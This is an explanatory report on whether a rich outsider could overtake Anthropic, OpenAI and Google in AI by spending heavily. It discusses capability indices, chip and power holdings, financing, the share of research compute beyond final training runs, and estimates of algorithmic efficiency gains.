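# Could a rich outsider overtake the leading AI developers by spending heavily on training?

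## What overtaking the leading developers would mean

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They write software, do research-level mathematics and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. As of December 2026, the strongest are Anthropic's Claude models, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini.

*Leading AI companies*, a data page from the research group Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Several other firms and the governments of most large economies could afford this. SpaceX, for example, which has absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, agreed to buy a single coding tool, Cursor, for $60 billion, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*. Yet none of these richer firms and governments has the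 best model. Perhaps money cannot buy the lead, or perhaps nobody has spent enough for long enough. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what a challenger would have to buy and what would count as overtaking the leaders.

### How developers make a model

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the network receives a very large body of text and other data, cut into short pieces called tokens, and predicts each token from the ones before it. After every batch, an algorithm shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the prediction error. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of information but is poor at completing tasks. In the later stage, reinforcement learning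 (RL), the model attempts tasks, such as programming problems with automatic tests, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Developers also train their models to follow instructions and respect limits, which they call alignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits that model to years of research on pretraining, RL and alignment. Finally, the developer tests the finished model, then either releases it to customers at a set price or keeps it in house.

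The unit of work in all this is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in the run or runs that produce a released model. For pretraining a common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

A model that uses 300 billion parameters on each of 30 trillion tokens takes about 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Developers also use computing power for experiments, abandoned runs and generating training data. The total for the released model does not include this research compute.

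FLOP measure the amount of computation done. Analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that performs roughly 10^15 FLOP a second at the precision common in training. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of its peak, a fairly ordinary figure, would finish the pretraining run above in about sixteen days. Analysts need a common unit because chips differ so much. Epoch AI estimates that the chip designer Broadcom shipped some 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100-equivalents.

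### Who leads, and by what measure

No single test can rank models for long, because the best models soon score near 100% on it. The usual measures therefore combine several tests, and two such measures matter most here.

The simpler one comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests on other companies' models. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests in four equally weighted areas: knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Since October 2026, 60% of the weight has been on tests with private questions or answers, so developers cannot easily train on them (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

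The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is more ambitious. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which puts models and tests on one scale by assuming that

score of model m on test b = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)).

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the test's difficulty, α_b is how steeply scores on that test rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all known scores at once (1,324 of them in the original paper), which makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

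| Developer | Artificial Analysis index, October–November 2026 | Epoch AI index, data of 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | Claude Fable 5: 162.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra: about 62 | GPT-5.5 Pro: 161.7 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon: 60 | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 157.1 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 | Kimi K3: 157.3 |

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Anthropic first and OpenAI second, with Google close behind. Anthropic's top model, Claude Fable 5.2, costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes for an average task on the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The median time for comparable models is about 13 minutes. The ECI column is three months older and doesn't include Gemini 4 or GPT-6, which is why Google looks weaker there.

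Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year on the ECI since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared (models that work through a problem at length before they answer). Seven points is therefore roughly half a year of progress. In the same data, thirteen models held the record in turn between September 2024 and June 2026, and none came from an outsider. OpenAI made ten of them, Google two and Anthropic one.

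Both measures have flaws. The Artificial Analysis index is mostly text and mostly English, and its ranking changes when the tests do, so how far behind an outsider appears depends a good deal on the choice of tests. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that, around the launch of GPT-6 Astra, the index showed it performing much like its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The next version of the index, with one test upgraded and another added, put GPT-6 Astra six points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and level with Claude Fable 5.1 in first place. The move to version 5 in October then widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, or soon will be able to) from 3 points to 12.

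The ECI rests on the assumption that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues concede is false. In their data, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding test and worse on a test involving images, where Gemini models did better than predicted. The simplification is still useful because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 between tests. But a specialised model can be excellent in its field and score low. A developer can also tune a model to the tests, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more, in which case they are further behind than their scores suggest. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and compares ECI points to IQ points, whose spacing comes from the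 statistician's assumptions. The same doubt applies to conversions from points to months, which are precise enough only for estimates like "about half a year".

### Four outcomes that people call success

An outsider that spends heavily will almost certainly produce better models each year, but it may get no closer to the leaders. If both gain 14 points a year, the gap stays the same, and each of the outsider's new models matches what the leaders sold some months before.

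An outsider catches up when it releases a model about as capable as the leaders' best at that time. To do this, it has to improve faster than they do. If it starts g points behind and gains u points a year while the leaders gain v, it draws level after g / (u − v) years. For example, if it starts seven points behind and the leaders gain 14 points a year, it needs to gain 17.5 points a year to draw level in two years. To do it in one year, it needs 21 points, which is 50% faster than the leaders and would be hard for a newcomer to achieve.

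A leapfrog means passing the leaders, which an outsider can do briefly through release timing because developers release models in steps. In the ECI data, a record stood for about 53 days on average, and the next model beat it by about two points. An outsider that trails the trend by less than two points can therefore hold the record for some weeks by releasing before the leaders' next step. Established labs often do this to one another: Google took the ECI record with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 and lost it to GPT-5.2 Pro 23 days later. In September 2026 Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 passed every Google model on the Artificial Analysis index, where Google's best stood tenth, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). By late October Google was back ahead of Meta, with its new Gemini 4 Argon directly behind the top five models, all from Anthropic and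 OpenAI. For a leapfrog to last beyond the leaders' next release, the outsider must also be ahead in the models it is still developing.

All these comparisons use released models. In August 2026 Axios reported that the leaders had more capable systems they hadn't released, including some they considered too sensitive to release. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in July, and an outsider finishes an equally capable one in October and releases it immediately. The outsider would appear to be three months behind when it was actually nine months behind. If the outsider also held its model back for six months, the two delays would cancel, so the error depends on the difference between them. A challenger that needs customers and attention has a strong reason to release quickly, so the gap between released models probably understates the lead.

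Two cases are hard to classify under these definitions. The first is SpaceX's Grok 4.6, which in August 2026 scored almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis index and just behind Claude Fable 5. The portfolio manager John Belton told Axios, "I wouldn't say they've caught up". One investor's impression of how the products compare is weak evidence, but Epoch AI's index supports it. Grok 4.6 scores 156.2 on that index and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161.1, a gap of roughly four months, and their 90% intervals do not overlap. Catching up concerns general capability, so a tie on one composite index is not enough when another shows a clear gap.

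The second case is a model that equals the leaders' best at a tenth of the price. Some models were partway there in July 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a cost per task of $2.75 for Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task and scored within three points of Claude Fable 5. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 cost $0.26 but was about eight points lower on the ECI. A true equal at a tenth of the price would have caught up with the leaders but not overtaken them, because rank here depends only on capability.

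A model can do better on a task by using more computation. In tests by Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, for ten times the cost. If the cheap model earned its score at low effort, its owner could spend the saving on more computation to raise the score, and perhaps take the lead. If the model was already at full effort, its owner couldn't raise the score this way. The leaders cut prices too. Artificial Analysis reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship of two months earlier, at about 15% of the cost per task. Selling a cheap model that matches the previous best may be a good business, but it would mean competing with similar models the leaders already sell.

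### The argument for the outsider

The case that a rich outsider could buy its way to the front rests on four premises.

1. Money buys computing power. An actor with enough cash can get chips, buildings and electricity on the leaders' scale or beyond it, and can get them soon enough to matter.
2. Computing power buys capability. More training compute, with more research compute behind it, yields a better model, and does so reliably enough that an investor can plan on it.
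3. The outsider can find, hire or copy whatever else it needs. Training also takes data and know-how, above all the methods that raise algorithmic efficiency, meaning the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. An outsider can work these methods out afresh, recruit people who already know them, read about them or imitate the leaders' models, and it can pay for data.
4. The leaders do not move out of reach meanwhile. Construction and training take time, and during that time the leaders' pace stays low enough for a well-funded challenger to beat.

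In the catch-up formula, the first three premises concern the outsider's speed, u, and the fourth concerns the leaders' speed, v. If all four hold, u exceeds v for long enough for the outsider to catch up. With a little luck in the timing of releases, the outsider also briefly leapfrogs the leaders.

Staying ahead takes more than overtaking the leaders, because the third premise also applies to the developers who have been overtaken. If methods leak so freely that an outsider can learn what Anthropic or OpenAI knows, then Anthropic and OpenAI can learn whatever the outsider invents to overtake them. Easier copying makes a lead harder to keep, unless the newcomer also has something the others cannot copy, such as a much larger stock of chips.

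## What money buys: chips, power and research

The argument that an outsider could overtake the leaders first assumes that money can buy computing power on their scale, and soon enough to matter. The evidence mostly supports the assumption about scale. Timing is a bigger problem, and so is the amount of computing power a developer needs for research, in addition to the training run that produces its model.

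### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the best public estimates of AI developers' computing power. It covers five of the developers with the most and counts everything each was using at the end of 2025, owned or rented, for research, training and serving customers.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
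| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Anthropic now has the highest-scoring models, but by these central estimates it had about two-thirds of OpenAI's computing power and only a fifth more than Meta's AI division. The ranges for Google, Anthropic and Meta overlap so much that their true order could be different.

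None of these developers publishes a full chip count, so Epoch AI estimates the totals largely from electricity capacity. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an H100 takes about 1,450 watts, counting its share of the server and the equipment around it. A newer Nvidia chip, the GB200, takes about 2,090 watts but has the computing power of 2.5 H100s. A gigawatt can therefore run roughly 690,000 H100s, or enough GB200s to equal 1.2 million H100s. For OpenAI's mix of chips, the figure is about 0.9 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, or about 1.7 million in total at the end of 2025. A second method, which divides OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion by rental prices, gives 1.64 million. The two results are close enough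 to make the OpenAI estimate fairly solid.

The Anthropic figure is shakier because it relies on a guess by OpenAI, which had an obvious reason to make its rival look small. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. About half of that power probably ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less work per watt than Nvidia's newest. One Amazon campus in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, alone held chips equivalent to about 470,000 H100s, so a total above a million is plausible. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, while the power figures would imply about three-quarters. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for its chips.

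Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI labs use, which makes the labs' share hard to estimate. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, around a quarter of the world's total, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. Half of its capacity went to Google Cloud, which rents chips to outsiders and runs Gemini for business customers. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind got 46% of the running total, but the share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. Meta owned 2.3 million and used roughly half of what it had running to choose the posts and advertisements people see on its platforms. Epoch AI calls its estimate of Meta's split "pretty rough".

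Together, the five developers used 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, but chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. The five developers' share is 38% with the shorter delay and 51% with the longer one. The shorter delay looks more realistic, since the cloud company CoreWeave cut its installation time from about three months to weeks during 2025. So the five probably used less than half of the world's supply. The rest went to advertising, which used a large amount, and to smaller language-model developers, open-weight models, image and video generation, biology and robotics.

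There is plenty of computing power that the leaders don't control, which helps an outsider, but others are already using it and the leaders are taking more of it every year. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of the world's computing power between them and kept growing at those relative rates, they would hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five.

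Growth has been similar in 2026. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill of nearly $10 billion would rent 2.3 to 3 million H100-equivalents at $1.50 to $2 an hour each, two to two and a half times what the company had in December 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. OpenAI will end the year with about 7 million H100-equivalents if its computing power quadruples again, which Epoch AI thinks is likely.

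Worldwide capacity also grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The third quarter's shipments alone, at 2 million H100-equivalents, exceeded all the capacity OpenAI was using nine months earlier.

### What slows a buyer with cash

Cash is the easiest input to get, even for a company with little of its own. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the financing of one Anthropic project. In November 2025, when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American data centres, and lenders have committed nearly that much.

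Most of the money is for chips. A company that exists only for this deal borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt's worth of TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments service the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which profits from every TPU, covers most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders wanted 5.75% interest on most of the Broadcom-backed debt and 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion. A similar arrangement raised another $15.2 billion to build five data centres totalling 1.43 gigawatts, with Google backing the rent payments.

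This weakens the case for the rich outsider. Lenders and suppliers were willing to provide the money Anthropic lacked, so the outsider's wealth wouldn't let it buy what Anthropic couldn't. It would only save the outsider some interest, at most 2.75 percentage points on the evidence of that one deal.

Suitable sites are harder to find than money, and Epoch AI concludes that finance won't be the first thing to hold the leaders back. Besides land, a data centre needs a large grid connection, permits, electrical equipment and a builder who is ready to start. Anthropic used several developers in different power markets so that it could build at all five sites at once. Even with the contracts signed and the loans agreed, the TPU racks take more than a year to arrive, so the lenders release the money for them in about 16 stages over that period.

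A newcomer also finds much of the future supply of computing capacity already committed. In April 2026, Anthropic signed expansions of several gigawatts with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave as a supplier. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports $800 billion in contracts for TPUs and other AI chips. Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028 for frontier developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The big cloud companies are also buying for themselves. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their expected capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion, though part of that goes to leases, power contracts and upkeep.

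More money can't quickly produce more chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made one to two million H100s in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Expanding an existing factory takes about two years, because the main supplier of the machines, the Dutch company ASML, needs 12 to 18 months to deliver them, and the factory then has to install and tune them. AI chips also need a special kind of fast memory that only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make in large quantities, so a buyer with processors on order may still have to wait for memory. Over a year or so, a large new order mostly takes chips from other customers and raises the price. The hourly price of renting a chip had been falling since 2023 but rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause.

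How long a buyer waits depends on how much capacity it wants. Epoch AI made the estimates below when the largest AI supercomputer was still xAI's Colossus, which ran on about 300 megawatts.

| What the buyer does | Investment | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rents chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buys chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Builds a data centre | about $3 billion | 1–2 years |
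| Builds a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Pays for a major upgrade of a chip factory | about $30 billion | 2 years |
| Pays for a new, cutting-edge chip factory | about $300 billion | 4–5 years |

As a rule of thumb, every tenfold increase in a data center's scale adds about a year to construction. This is an average, and a determined builder can beat it, as xAI did when it finished Colossus in 122 days. Other projects take longer than average. Meta's Hyperion, a site of more than 1.5 gigawatts, was on course to take four to five years.

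Delay puts an outsider further behind because the largest data centres keep getting larger. Since August 2024 the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Suppose that trend continues and an outsider orders a copy of today's largest site. If it builds as fast as xAI did, the record will have grown by half by the time the site opens. If construction takes two years, the site will open with about a tenth of the record capacity.

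So a challenger has to order enough computing capacity to match the leaders' future size. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts. Twelve gigawatts of GB200 chips would be about 14.5 million H100-equivalents, close to the worldwide total in operation at the end of 2025. Anthropic's project cost around $30 billion per gigawatt for the racks and more than $10 billion per gigawatt for the buildings. At similar prices, owning twelve gigawatts would cost about half a trillion dollars. OpenAI rents its capacity, so it doesn't pay that sum up front.

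Renting is also the outsider's best shortcut. A million H100-equivalents at $2 to $3 an hour each would cost $17.5 billion to $26 billion a year. That many chips is a small share of world capacity, and companies do rent out whole data centres. SpaceX, for example, has rented Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. The outsider would have to outbid companies that earn money from every chip, and would probably have to commit to a contract of several years. An outsider willing to pay above the market rate could rent a million within a year or so, but almost no one could match OpenAI's whole fleet in 2027.

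### What a final run costs

A million H100-equivalents is a lot of computing power by the standard of a single training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, price a run with the formula

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour,

where utilisation is the fraction of its peak that a chip achieves in practice.

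A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 69 million chip-hours on H100s. This assumes that each chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP a second and 40% utilisation, so it does 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost roughly $140 million to $210 million. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would finish it in about 29 days.

The result depends heavily on utilisation. Denain and Wu assume only 15–35% for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections. For RL they assume 5–20%, because the chips spend much of their time generating attempts at tasks. At 10% utilisation, the same run would cost $560 million to $830 million. Developers who shift work from pretraining to RL therefore pay more for each FLOP.

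These sums are small compared with what the outsiders have, and similar to what the leaders seem to pay. According to a statement posted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Anthropic said in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" and used less than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, one of its largest models of that period, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The midpoints of those ranges imply a cost of about $400 million.

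According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan's post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says some of these models advanced the frontier and credits better methods for much of the gain.

At 40% utilisation, the outsider's million H100-equivalents would deliver about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, about 35 times as much as the run above. (Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents by 8-bit arithmetic, but this estimate uses the 16-bit rate, which is about half as fast on an H100, and assumes that other chips slow down in the same proportion.) This would cost $4.8 billion to $7.2 billion, less than Anthropic spends on computing in a quarter.

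A rich outsider can therefore afford a much larger final training run than most of the 2026 Claude models had. But the size of that run alone doesn't decide who leads, because if it did, somebody would already have bought the lead.

### Most of the computing power goes to research

Before the final training run, a developer tests ideas on small models and retests the promising ones at larger sizes. These experiments and the developer's other research compute cost far more than the final run.

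OpenAI's accounts for 2024 are the best-known evidence. According to press reports, the company spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on serving customers. The reports also gave $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a larger cost spread over several years. Epoch AI took "several years" to mean two and so counted $2 billion for research compute, which brought research and development to $5 billion. It then estimated that the final training runs of the models OpenAI released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the video model Sora Turbo, cost about half a billion dollars, or 9.6% of the $5 billion.

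The accounts come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections. The assumption that OpenAI spread the research cost over two years is a guess, but it doesn't affect the result much. Final runs would be 12% of the total if OpenAI had spread the cost over one year, and 8% over three years.

Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu), which had to publish their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Over roughly a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D computing and Z.ai spent $216 million. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. All three shares are of money spent, and the final runs' share of the arithmetic was probably higher, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often, between jobs or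 after a crash.

A developer can increase its research budget without making its final training run bigger. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. An outsider looking only at final runs would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI was cutting back.

Anthropic also spends more on computing for research than for customers. In 2025 it spent $4.1 billion on R&D computing and $2.7 billion on serving customers, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports. Its filing for the stock market listing shows a computing bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. According to Downing, most of that went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. A 10^26 FLOP training run at $210 million is 2.4% of the bill. Anthropic trains several models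 a year, but it would take about twenty such runs to use up even half of the $8.9 billion.

Anthropic published its own breakdown in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that in the week of 13–20 July about 6% of its AI R&D computing went to safety work and about 12% to R&D that AI systems carried out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* repeats these figures. Anthropic classified research by its purpose and by who did it, so its figures can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 9.6%. They also cover only one week, and a week with a big training run could look quite different.

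### What a follower can leave out

The strongest point in the outsider's favour so far is that it would not need computing to serve users. OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for this. An outsider with no products could have matched OpenAI's research capacity at the end of that year with around 900,000 H100-equivalents instead of 1.74 million.

Customers bring in revenue, however. Anthropic's revenue had passed $47 billion a year by May 2026, more than its annual rate of spending on computing in the third quarter. The outsider has to fund everything itself for as long as the effort takes. Chips that serve customers are also free at quiet times, and a source told Axios that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to save money. Anthropic therefore uses some of the capacity it pays for to serve users for research at night.

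An unscrupulous developer trying to catch up might drop safety work. By Anthropic's figures, that would free about 6% of R&D computing, which is too little to change the outcome of the race.

Any large savings would have to come from experiments. A follower can copy some of what the leaders have worked out, and even just knowing that something works saves effort, because the follower doesn't have to explore the alternatives first. If this helps a lot, followers should use a larger share of their R&D computing for final training runs than the leaders do.

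For every dollar spent on final training runs, OpenAI spent $9.40 on other R&D computing, Z.ai $7.10 and MiniMax $3.40. These ratios allow a crude estimate of how much companies save by learning from others. If such learning explains the whole difference, it cut Z.ai's ratio by about a quarter compared with OpenAI's, and MiniMax's by nearly two-thirds.

The MiniMax figure is doubtful because a large part of its final-run spending went on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's final runs fall to 12.2% of R&D computing, almost the same as Z.ai's. That is a lower limit, since the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. As Denain and Wu say, three companies are too few to settle the question. But neither follower had stopped experimenting, since both still spent several times as much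 on research as on final runs.

A follower has to test its own version of a method at increasing sizes before it commits hundreds of millions of dollars, because a method that works on one developer's data, chips and code may fail on another's, and some problems appear only at large scale. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explaining the reason for such tests on a podcast: "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing". Leaders also don't usually publish their failures, so a follower repeats many of them.

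Copying also takes time. Epoch AI notes that even a developer that understood a rival's new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run. The rival would keep improving during that time.

Could the outsider make up for weaker researchers by giving them more chips? Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives a rough exchange rate:

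progress in methods ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

In this formula, labour includes work by AI systems. Doubling the research compute with the same labour speeds up progress by 37%. A developer with half the leaders' research labour would need 2.3 times their research compute to keep pace. The exponents are assumptions, and the formula doesn't account for whether the researchers have good ideas. But it does reflect the fact that researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas are right, and that extra chips are of little use without ideas worth testing.

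These figures give the approximate cost of matching a leader's research in late 2026. Anthropic is spending on computing at a rate of close to $40 billion a year. If two-thirds of that goes to R&D, as the split in the first half suggests, it spends about $27 billion a year on research. If OpenAI still divides its computing evenly, $25 billion of its $50 billion goes to research. An outsider that learned from others as well as Z.ai did could match them with about $20 billion a year, and one that did as well as MiniMax, on the generous reading, with about $11 billion, final runs included.

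Several companies and many governments could pay that for a year. They would have to keep increasing it, because the leaders' total spending has been growing three- or fourfold a year. At that pace, the $25 billion to $27 billion would become $75 billion to $110 billion in 2027. The discount for learning from others would also shrink as the outsider approached the leaders, because it applies only to methods others have already found.

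## Algorithmic efficiency and how fast it improves

The outsider's second premise, that more computing power produces more capable models, is true, but the size of the gain depends on the developer's methods, which improve every year. An outsider with last year's methods needs more chips than the leaders to train an equally good model. How many more depends on how fast the methods improve, and estimates of that rate differ widely.

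### Effective compute

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines better software by how much training compute it saves. With a fixed set of methods, more training compute gives a more capable model, so capability plotted against compute is a rising line. A better method shifts the line to the left, so a developer can reach the same capability with less compute, or a higher capability with the same compute.

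Effective compute puts both kinds of progress into one number:

E = A × C.

Here C is training compute in FLOP, and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a reference date, when A equals 1. If a developer trains a model on 10^26 FLOP with methods three times as efficient as those of the reference date, the model's effective compute is 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It should be about as capable as a model trained on 3 × 10^26 FLOP with the older methods.

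Researchers can't observe A, so they infer it from models that reach the same score with different amounts of compute. If one year's model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP and the next year's gets the same score after 10^25, A has risen sixfold. Exact pairs like this are rare. Ho and colleagues therefore fitted a line to the capability scores they had calculated from benchmarks:

capability = k × ln(C) + b.

The slope k is the gain in capability each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The height of the line, b, reflects the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year and k stays the same, a developer needs exp(Δb / k) times less compute to reach any given capability.

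To measure k, Ho and colleagues needed models that differ in size but share the same methods and data. They used three generations of Meta's open-weight Llama models, with four models in each, and got an average k of 0.168. They then calculated b for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. They left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model, because their own training compute doesn't reflect everything that went into them. Since exp(0.297 / 0.168) is about 6, the compute needed for a given capability was falling about sixfold a year.

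A rough check supports this figure. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year on the same scale, so better methods explain a little over half of the rise. The other 0.25 units would take a 4.5-fold yearly increase in training compute, which is close to the 4.1-fold increase that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites for notable models.

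The slope also converts score gaps between developers into compute gaps. Ho and colleagues' scale is the ECI in different units, and at their central slope a tenfold increase in compute corresponds to about nine ECI points. A model seven points behind the leader therefore has about a sixth of the leader's effective compute. With the slopes of the individual Llama families, the fraction ranges from a quarter to a twelfth.

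### Estimates from twofold to twentyfold

Ho and colleagues' sixfold estimate is very uncertain. The first two Llama generations imply gains of fivefold and fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. Capability rises less steeply with compute in the Llama 3.1 family, so better methods must account for more of the progress. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of this result but found no strong reason to exclude it. With statistical error included, the yearly gain could be anywhere from no gain to fiftyfold. When they tracked the models with the most efficient methods at each date instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40.

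Other approaches mostly give lower rates. *What's going on with AI progress and trends as of 5/2025*, a post on the Alignment Forum, estimates recent gains in pretraining at threefold a year or somewhat less, and overall progress at about 4.5-fold a year, including RL and other improvements.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes over the same period made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

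Patel and Han could test only public methods, in runs ten million times smaller than a 10^26 FLOP run. The leading developers can measure their own progress at full scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses how they do it. Suppose a company trains a model in 2026 on 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It uses the scaling curve of its 2025 methods to estimate how much compute those methods would have needed to produce an equally good model, say 10^26 FLOP. The efficiency gain is the ratio of the two figures, about threefold. Davidson invented these numbers to illustrate the calculation, but mentions rumours of real gains of tenfold a year.

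Anthropic's Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan can see scaling curves that outside analysts can't, so this is strong evidence that better methods produce large gains. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits the large share of computing power that developers use for experiments.

Kaplan also reports that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. This could bias estimates like Ho and colleagues', which depend on public figures for compute. Analysts who overestimate every model's compute by the same factor still get the yearly rate of efficiency improvement right, but if they overestimate how fast compute grew, their estimate of that rate is too low because they credit compute with gains that came from better methods.

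### Why large runs gain the most

Another possible cause of the slow progress in Patel and Han's small runs is that some methods save little compute in a small run but a great deal in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues call these methods scale-dependent, and found that such methods account for most of the progress the team could trace.

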